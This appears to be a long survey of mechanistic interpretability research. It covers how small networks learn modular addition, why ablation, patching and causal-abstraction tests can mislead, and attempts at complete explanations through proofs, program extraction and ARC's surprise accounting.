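For n = 113, q = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, which fits the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found in their main runs. A modulus ten times larger needs only two more. In experiments over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly as the logarithm of n.

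The researchers tested networks with one to four layers over many training settings. In most first-layer neurons, the activation before ReLU was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the MLPs' neurons with fitted waves preserved 100% accuracy in every layer. In transformers, later layers also contained waves in a + b, so fits without them were not accurate enough.

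The description covers both the Clock and the Pizza partly because it omits the steps on which they differ. It still makes falsifiable claims, such as the logarithmic growth. The paper conjectures that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets, and cites the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues as support. It does not test groups between modular addition and full sets of permutations. It also doesn't explain why a one-layer network without a trainable embedding learns every frequency, while one with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer learns only a handful.

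### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers then questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza really differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape formed by each group's activations over all pairs of inputs. Each neuron adds two waves before ReLU,

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

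where the phases φ and φ′ shift the waves. If φ equals φ′ in every neuron, the group's activations depend only on the sum of the two embedded points. They then fill a flat disc, as the Pizza implies. If the phases vary independently, the activations keep track of both angles separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points flattens the torus into the disc.

The comparison covered hundreds of networks of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that receive the sum of the two embeddings, and MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side. Only the MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side formed tori. The transformers with ordinary attention mostly formed discs, like the supposed Pizzas. A Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also formed discs. In later layers and in the logits, the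 representations in all four kinds moved towards a circle on which position encodes the sum.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it doesn't arise naturally. Their evidence for similar shapes is strong, but the conclusion goes further than that evidence. When they recalculated gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance on their own networks, neither measure always separated the two kinds of transformer, though gradient symmetricity still differed strongly on average. They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention responded to a + b before ReLU, which means that attention had done some multiplying. Nanda and colleagues had also seen attention heads form products at two frequencies. In these networks the Clock and the Pizza look more like ends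 of a range, with most trained transformers nearer the Pizza than first described.

### Polynomials and pictures

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on other operations modulo 97. For subtraction, the network learned an embedding with a few frequencies, much like the one for addition, but treated the two inputs asymmetrically. For multiplication, the network used every frequency about equally.

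The multiplication result may come from the order of the numbers rather than a different algorithm. As Power and colleagues had noted, multiplication modulo 97 without zero is addition modulo 96 with the numbers renamed. A pair of waves over the renamed numbers contains all the ordinary frequencies equally when the numbers return to their usual order. When Furuta and colleagues reused parts of trained networks without changing them, an embedding trained on addition hindered multiplication, while the layers between the embedding and the output transferred well in both directions. One would expect this if the two networks label the numbers differently but process them similarly.

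The pattern was less clear for more complicated operations. Networks that learned polynomials with convenient factors, such as (a + b)⁴, often combined the Fourier patterns of simpler operations. Networks that learned polynomials that could not be factorised showed no clear pattern.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, studied the task in a diffusion model, which generates an image step by step from random noise. The model received images of two letters standing for numbers a and b modulo 23 and had to draw the letter for their sum. It grokked the task when each letter always had the same image. Its attention carried waves in a and b at four frequencies. At the input to the MLP's non-linear function, products such as cos(wa) sin(wb) had mostly replaced these waves, with the signs and pairings that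 the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum require. The multiplication therefore happens before the non-linear function, as in the Clock, so it is hard to maintain that networks never learn the Clock's central step.

With 256 different images of each letter, the model appeared to compute the answer first and refine the drawing afterwards. Kim and colleagues tested this by inserting a wrong letter at different stages. The model could correct the letter early but not later, and a measure of the concentration of its frequencies predicted when correction failed (R² = 0.84).

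### Where the networks agree

The networks are most alike in their features. On the tasks that researchers have decoded, they mostly represent each input with waves or, for other groups, with the matrix entries that replace waves. They use several of these in parallel and add up the results so that the right answer stands out. Weak universality therefore holds up well for features, although the many embeddings that failed the test for circles and the polynomials without a clear pattern may be exceptions.

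The networks differ in how they combine the two inputs. A network may use attention to multiply the waves, add them and pass the result through ReLU, or do some of each. A Pizza should therefore be least confident when its inputs lie nearly opposite each other on its main circles, while a Clock's confidence should depend much less on the distance between them. Networks differ most in which frequencies or representations they use and in how many neurons carry each one. These can change with the random seed, so researchers have to measure them in every network.

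## How tests of a proposed mechanism can mislead, 2017 to 2026

Interpretability researchers seldom know in advance how a network works, so when a test supports their account, they can't easily tell whether the test is reliable. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early games console used an almost identical one. An earlier project had photographed the 6502 and mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of behaviour.

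### Lesions in a microprocessor

They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the remaining transistors were needed for only one game. Transistors make up adders and other simple parts that every program can use, so none is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, but a neuroscientist who found cells like these in a brain might call them *Donkey Kong* cells.

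Methods that only record activity did no better. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Another method used statistics to find which regions influence others. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

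The measurements were accurate but did not reveal how the chip was designed. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders and registers together carry out instructions. A game uses many of these parts at once, so if it fails when one is missing, the failure reveals little about what that part did. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A modular addition network is close to that case because it has only one task, whereas a language model is more like the chip running games.

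### Ablation and backup parts

Ablation, the neural network equivalent of a lesion, can also mislead because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for some of the damage. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which would have encouraged redundancy. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and, once it is removed, a later head adds 2 more than before. The logit falls by only 1, so the first head looks less important than it is.

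Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single attention head is ablated. One cause is the final layer normalisation, whose scaling depends on the overall size of the residual stream, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. A few neurons also changed their output in ways that restored part of the lost effect. The compensation was usually incomplete, but on some prompts it exceeded the head's original effect. Because it varied widely between prompts, investigators can't apply a standard correction for it.

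Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out that setting activations to zero or to their average can put a network into a state that never normally occurs. Performance may then fall even if the part carried no relevant information. Redwood Research recommends replacing the part's activations with those from a randomly chosen input, which stay within the usual range but are unrelated to the current input.

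### Patching a dormant pathway

Activation patching also uses values from real inputs, but this doesn't protect it when researchers patch only one direction in a layer's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

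y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The first hidden number, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Patching along a direction d moves the hidden state h towards another input's state h′, but only along d:

h + [ (h′ − h)·d / (d·d) ] d.

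The hidden state is (3, 0, 3) in a run on x = 3 and (5, 0, 5) in a run on x = 5, a difference of (2, 0, 2). When the first run is patched from the second along the direction d = (1, 1, 0), the fraction is 2/2 = 1, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) and gives the hidden state (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

| Patched from the run on 5 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
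| h₁ only | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₂ only | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₃ only | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) works as well as patching h₃, the real route, if we look only at the output. The direction combines a varying number that doesn't affect the output with one that does but is the same for every input. The patch uses variation in the first number to change the second, which puts the network in the state (4, 1, 3), a state no input could produce.

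Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and end with words such as "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Mary. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. In one MLP layer, patching along the learned direction reduced the right name's lead in logits by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, with the reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

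Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even sensible explanations count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network lends the objection some support, because rotating its three hidden numbers produces an equivalent network in which (1, 1, 0) is the real route. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

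In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine the related question of why patching along a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. This happens in the toy network with the direction (1, 1, 1). Patching along it raises the output from 3 to 7, and patching everything else lowers it from 3 to 1. The two changes, +4 and −2, add up to the correct +2.

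In six small language models judging film reviews, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as switching the entire input. The usual objective for training a direction keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is therefore a useful check. It would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, but not (1, 1, 0), whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state.

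### What causal scrubbing lets through

Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once. The researcher specifies which parts of a network carry out which steps, and a program randomly replaces activations in ways that should not hurt performance if the hypothesis is right. Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part A should produce the same result on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the program can swap part A's activations between the two inputs. It can't do this for part B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the program can replace its activation with the one from any other input. The hypothesis passes if the network performs as well as before.

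Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on artificial examples whose workings they knew. It accepted correct hypotheses but also some false ones. A wrong replacement may improve the answers to some inputs and worsen the answers to others, leaving the average loss unchanged.

A hypothesis can also pass because it specifies little. The hypothesis that a network computes a + b modulo 113, with no intermediate steps, would pass causal scrubbing whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that the method can distinguish two procedures for sorting a list if the hypothesis divides the procedure into steps. The researcher still has to propose those steps. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

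### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Different mechanisms can pass the same test, as the dispute over cosets showed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many can. They borrowed the statistical term "identifiability" to mean that the evidence fits only one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These formulas have different intermediate steps, so one can ask which one a network uses. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

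They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

One study started with two algorithms for XOR, each written as a formula, and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the formula's intermediate values. It tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace those neurons' activations with their activations on another input to check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

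As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

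The disagreement is probably smaller than these totals suggest, since many of the circuits may differ by only a neuron or a connection. But the two formulas for XOR describe different calculations, and both passed the strictest test perfectly.

Researchers have since found several circuits for one task in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, including one with three connections, none of them indispensable. Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found them interchangeable in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion weights, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique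 and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found alternative circuits more often when the model was unsure of its answer.

### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions belong to a theory called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping that links its variables to the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activations in the network always lead to the same answer. Most researchers use linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions, but a mapping can also be nonlinear.

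Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction almost any algorithm fits any network that performs the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
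- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The middle assumptions explain why the test can mislead. If a hidden state identifies the input, an unrestricted mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from it. If each possible answer also has some state that leads to it, the mapping can select a state that produces the algorithm's answer. The mapping then does the calculation, and the network hardly needs to do anything.

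Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such mappings. They tested an algorithm that completes a sentence with the right name by first determining the order in which the names occur. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. The mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A linear mapping followed the network's real ability more closely as training progressed, although it sometimes scored higher than the network.

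### Ways to choose between explanations

The most direct response is to restrict the mapping. A linear mapping is less able to do the calculation itself, but it will miss any information that the network stores in a non-linear form. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards: assigning separate groups of neurons to separate variables, testing the parts that the explanation leaves out, and intervening on several variables at once. It notes that a sufficiently complicated mapping can still pass the tests.

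Preferring the simplest explanation has limits. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, it still left more than one candidate, and they question whether one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. A small circuit may also combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one circuit for two tasks reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found separately for each task.

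Predicting results on new inputs is a better test, as the failure on unfamiliar names shows. An explanation that is only a memorised relation between activations and answers should fail when the inputs change. Such a test is harder to arrange for modular addition, where researchers can list every input, but the account by Nanda and colleagues has another safeguard. Its formulas for the activations are short sums of waves with a few fitted coefficients, so they can do little of the addition themselves.

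One can also accept several explanations of a network, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that any explanation that predicts the effect of an intervention may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model's output. The comparison with mechanics does not hold when two explanations agree only on the inputs tested, because they may predict different behavior on other inputs. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), causal abstraction also does not allow for an explanation that is partly right, because an algorithm either is an abstraction of a network or is not.

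### Networks with a known answer

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand, and interpretability researchers have built networks for this purpose. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights, so a researcher can apply an interpretability method to the transformer and compare the result with the program. For *TracrBench* (2024), Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121 such programs with their compiled transformers. They had hoped that language models would write most of the programs, but GPT-4-turbo produced correct versions of only 57 of 101.

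Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a harder case, a puzzle that the trading firm published with all the weights. The network output 0 for almost every text. A university student called Alex saw that the weights were whole numbers, which meant that someone had designed them by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers, each between 0 and 255, with 16 stored ones. For each number v and its stored counterpart x, they computed

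ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 if v = x and 0 for any other whole number. The network then added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the output was 1 only if all 16 matched.

The rest was hard to analyze. Alex merged redundant neurons, reducing about 2 million to 75,000, but automatic solvers still could not find an input that produced a 1. He made progress when he noticed that the widths of the layers repeated 32 times. This suggested a hash function, which scrambles text into a fixed-length code that is very hard to reverse. He compared the network's internal values with the output of several common hash functions, and MD5 matched. He matched neurons to the variables in MD5 only later. To solve the puzzle, he still had to try pairs of English words until one gave the stored code.

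Alex also discovered, by examining the network itself, that it computed MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters because its first seven layers stored the length in the wrong form. Jane Street had not intended this, so even the designers' description of their network was idealised.

Success on built networks may not carry over to trained ones. A compiler gives each variable its own place in the activations, but training can spread a feature over many neurons, store several features in the same neurons and leave behind backup parts or remnants of memorisation. Alex could recognise MD5 because it was already in textbooks, but a trained network may use a procedure that nobody has written down. *Tracr* lists limited realism among the drawbacks of compiled models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied the same tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers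 had built into a model met the criteria well, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

Some tests use networks trained on data labelled by a rule that others must infer. The researcher Stephen Casper published two such networks as challenges. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes how a team inferred the rule for an image network, and the team's answer was confirmed to be right. These networks have the complications of real training, but their creator knows only the labelling rule. A network can learn to apply that rule in more than one way, so a correct answer doesn't confirm the team's account of the steps inside the network.

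## Attempts at complete accounts of very small networks, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, some researchers have used a stricter test of explanations than interventions: whether an explanation lets them work out a network's accuracy without running it on every input. The result may be a proof that the accuracy is at least some figure, or an estimate without a guarantee. In both cases, a gap in the explanation makes the result weaker or means that it takes more computation.

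### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. At the last position, the head attends to all four numbers and copies them in proportion to the attention each receives. Attention increases about 3.4-fold each time a number's value goes up by one, so the largest number usually dominates.

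Running such a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences gives its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Adding one number to each sequence would multiply the work by more than 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show, for example, that the network must get the sequence 12, 25, 40, 7 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 12, 12, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. Each simpler sequence has the same largest and last numbers as the original and at most one other number, so there are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations to check. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the proof can assume the worst order for each combination without weakening its result much.

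To shorten the proof further, the researchers grouped together all the numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for the group. They also bounded the contributions of different parts of the network separately. The guarantees below are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
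| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for incompatible worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much harm as possible. Suppose one part of a network adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the last number is low and 10 when it is high, while another part adds 10 when the number is low and 0 when it is high. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's minimum separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues' correction adds the second part's average effect in each case to the first part before taking any minimum. This raises the guarantee to 10 in the example, and it doubled the guarantee in their networks.

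Unexplained noise is harder to deal with. In these networks, the table that sets how strongly the head attends to each number is almost a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, and replacing the table with that pattern changes little. But the network produces the table by multiplying four matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The same problem can arise even in the route that carries the last number straight to the output, which has a negligible effect on the answers. A crude bound on the error from simplifying this route reduced the guarantee to 0.0003%, while a better bound kept it at 63.3%.

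Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern. A proof can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to grade explanations, however researchers found them. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks. The researchers also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

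### The MLP as numerical integration

These transformers had no MLP. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network did, but they had described it only by fitting formulas to its activations. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained in *Modular addition without black-boxes* how an MLP can do its part of the calculation. They studied networks that add modulo 59 using constant attention and the Pizza algorithm, so their account doesn't directly cover the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

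In a Pizza, the MLP receives waves in (a + b)/2 and has to produce waves in a + b, at twice the frequency. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one wave with some phase φ, and that its output weights form a wave in the candidate answer c with phase 2φ. Apart from a scaling factor that depends on a − b, the neuron contributes

ReLU[ cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) ] × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. If there were a neuron for every phase, their contributions would add up to an integral:

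∫ ReLU[ cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) ] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs.

A wave that has passed through ReLU contains a component at twice its frequency, which is why this works. For any angle u,

ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + (1/2) cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u − ...

The output weights, with their doubled phases, match the cos 2u term. The other terms cancel when the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle. A real network has a limited number of neurons at each frequency, so it approximates the integral with a sum, just as adding up rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width depends on the size of its weights.

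This description lets researchers bound the MLP's error without trying every pair of inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle can't be far from it, and one pass over the neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error was 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, but the bound they could prove was 48 to 70%. The gap is large because neighbouring errors partly cancel, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. Their bound also covers only this step of the MLP, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

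In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. Of the frequencies these 100 networks used, 82% had errors below 10%.

Yip and colleagues also found that the logits of these supposed Pizzas fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It contributes roughly

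−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)),

which supports the right answer most strongly when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza's own signal vanishes. Trained networks should therefore lose less confidence on such pairs than the Pizza formula implies. Zhong and colleagues had tested that formula with a single circle left in the embedding, which would also have removed the weaker wave. The derivation is approximate, because it treats the second wave as if it passed through ReLU alone.

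### Extracting a program automatically

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to take people out of the process. Their system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and converts it into a Python program in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task with 100% accuracy.
2. It transforms the weights into a simpler, equivalent form, and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number.
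3. It collects the hidden states, which tend to form clusters, and assigns each cluster a few bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output, and puts them in a loop.

The third step resembles the automaton extraction of the 1990s, but MIPS produces formulas rather than a state diagram. For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS converted into two bits, the output and the carry. The resulting program adds in columns in the usual way. At each step it takes the two input digits and the previous carry. The new output is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The researchers then used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

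Without the second step, the program can be hard to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without this step wrote a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, it wrote a program that stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. A dozen of the tasks MIPS solved are easy ones that only require recalling or adding recent numbers. MIPS failed to extract programs for finding the largest or smallest number seen so far. It handled running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

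Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons MIPS failed. Sometimes noise in the hidden states gave a few entries the wrong whole number, so no simple formula fitted. Other networks, including those that reported the most frequent digit so far, stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't represent. Even when MIPS succeeds, it doesn't rule out other programs, because it tries every way of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

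### Estimates and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including by accident, and that it is hard to prove that no hidden pattern exists. Its example is that mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, but proving this seemed out of reach when ARC wrote.

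ARC's alternative is to assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and then calculate a best estimate. The estimate may change when someone finds more structure. ARC's estimate for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

An estimate without a guarantee needs some other test of quality, and ARC proposed surprise accounting. It measures in bits how surprising a network's behaviour remains once one has the explanation:

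total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation has to take as given. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be to someone who knew only those facts.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible settings. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and the explanation and remaining surprise then total 1 + 256 log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes another 22 bits, and the output then has to be TRUE, so the total falls to 23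 bits.

ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network. A table of memorised answers can therefore be a complete explanation if the network has no simpler structure. However, the number of bits depends on which alternatives one considers. For example, the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND was the only alternative.

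### AlgZoo

Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights to test how far complete explanation can go. ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks that read n numbers and report the position of the second largest. A network with d hidden neurons starts with every neuron at zero and updates them after each number x_t:

h_(t+1) = ReLU( W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t ).

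After the last number, the network computes the logits as W_oh h_n. It has d + d² + nd weights, all in three matrices. W_hi feeds each new number to the hidden neurons and has d weights, W_hh connects the hidden neurons to one another and has d², and W_oh produces the n logits and has nd.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
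| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Largely complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives a hand-written network that does this task perfectly, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. On the sequence 3, 5, its hidden neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number. After the second, they hold ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The logits are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

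The trained version with 10 weights comes close to this. The difference between its logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and change from one region of the inputs to another. In four of the six regions, the larger coefficient always favours the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network errs only in the thin slices that this mismatch leaves, which gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

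ARC's explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four weights in W_hh exceeds 1 in size. Comparing the coefficients adds 4 bits across the four easy regions and 22 across the other two. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, though the comparison is rough.

Going through the regions one by one would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to treat several regions at once. This estimated the accuracy about as efficiently as running the network on random sequences, and ARC considers the explanation more or less complete. The analysis also showed how to write a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

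In the network with 432 weights, ARC has worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After 2, 5, 7, for example, they hold about 5 and 2. Other neurons use these two values to compute what the maximum would be without one recent number. This helps because the maximum falls only when the largest number is removed, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

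ARC used the idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. ARC also had no way to track how the approximations add up, so its explanation does not adequately account for the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

Readers took the analysis further in comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*. One fitted the activations of four neurons closely (R² = 0.992) with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, but called this far from a complete explanation. A second reader found that the network reached 100% accuracy with every number except the two largest set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other numbers. The same reader showed that the whole calculation is linear once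 one knows which neurons are active at each step. Another commenter asked for an estimate of the accuracy deduced from the weights, and the second reader replied with further analysis but was unsure that it met the request.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC now concentrates on a more practical test, which compares an estimate with the result of running the network on random inputs. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of

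Var / N,

where Var is the variance of the network's output. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a suitable explanation should always make it possible to do at least as well with the same amount of computing, by reasoning from the network's structure. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. An explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, so ARC also requires good estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

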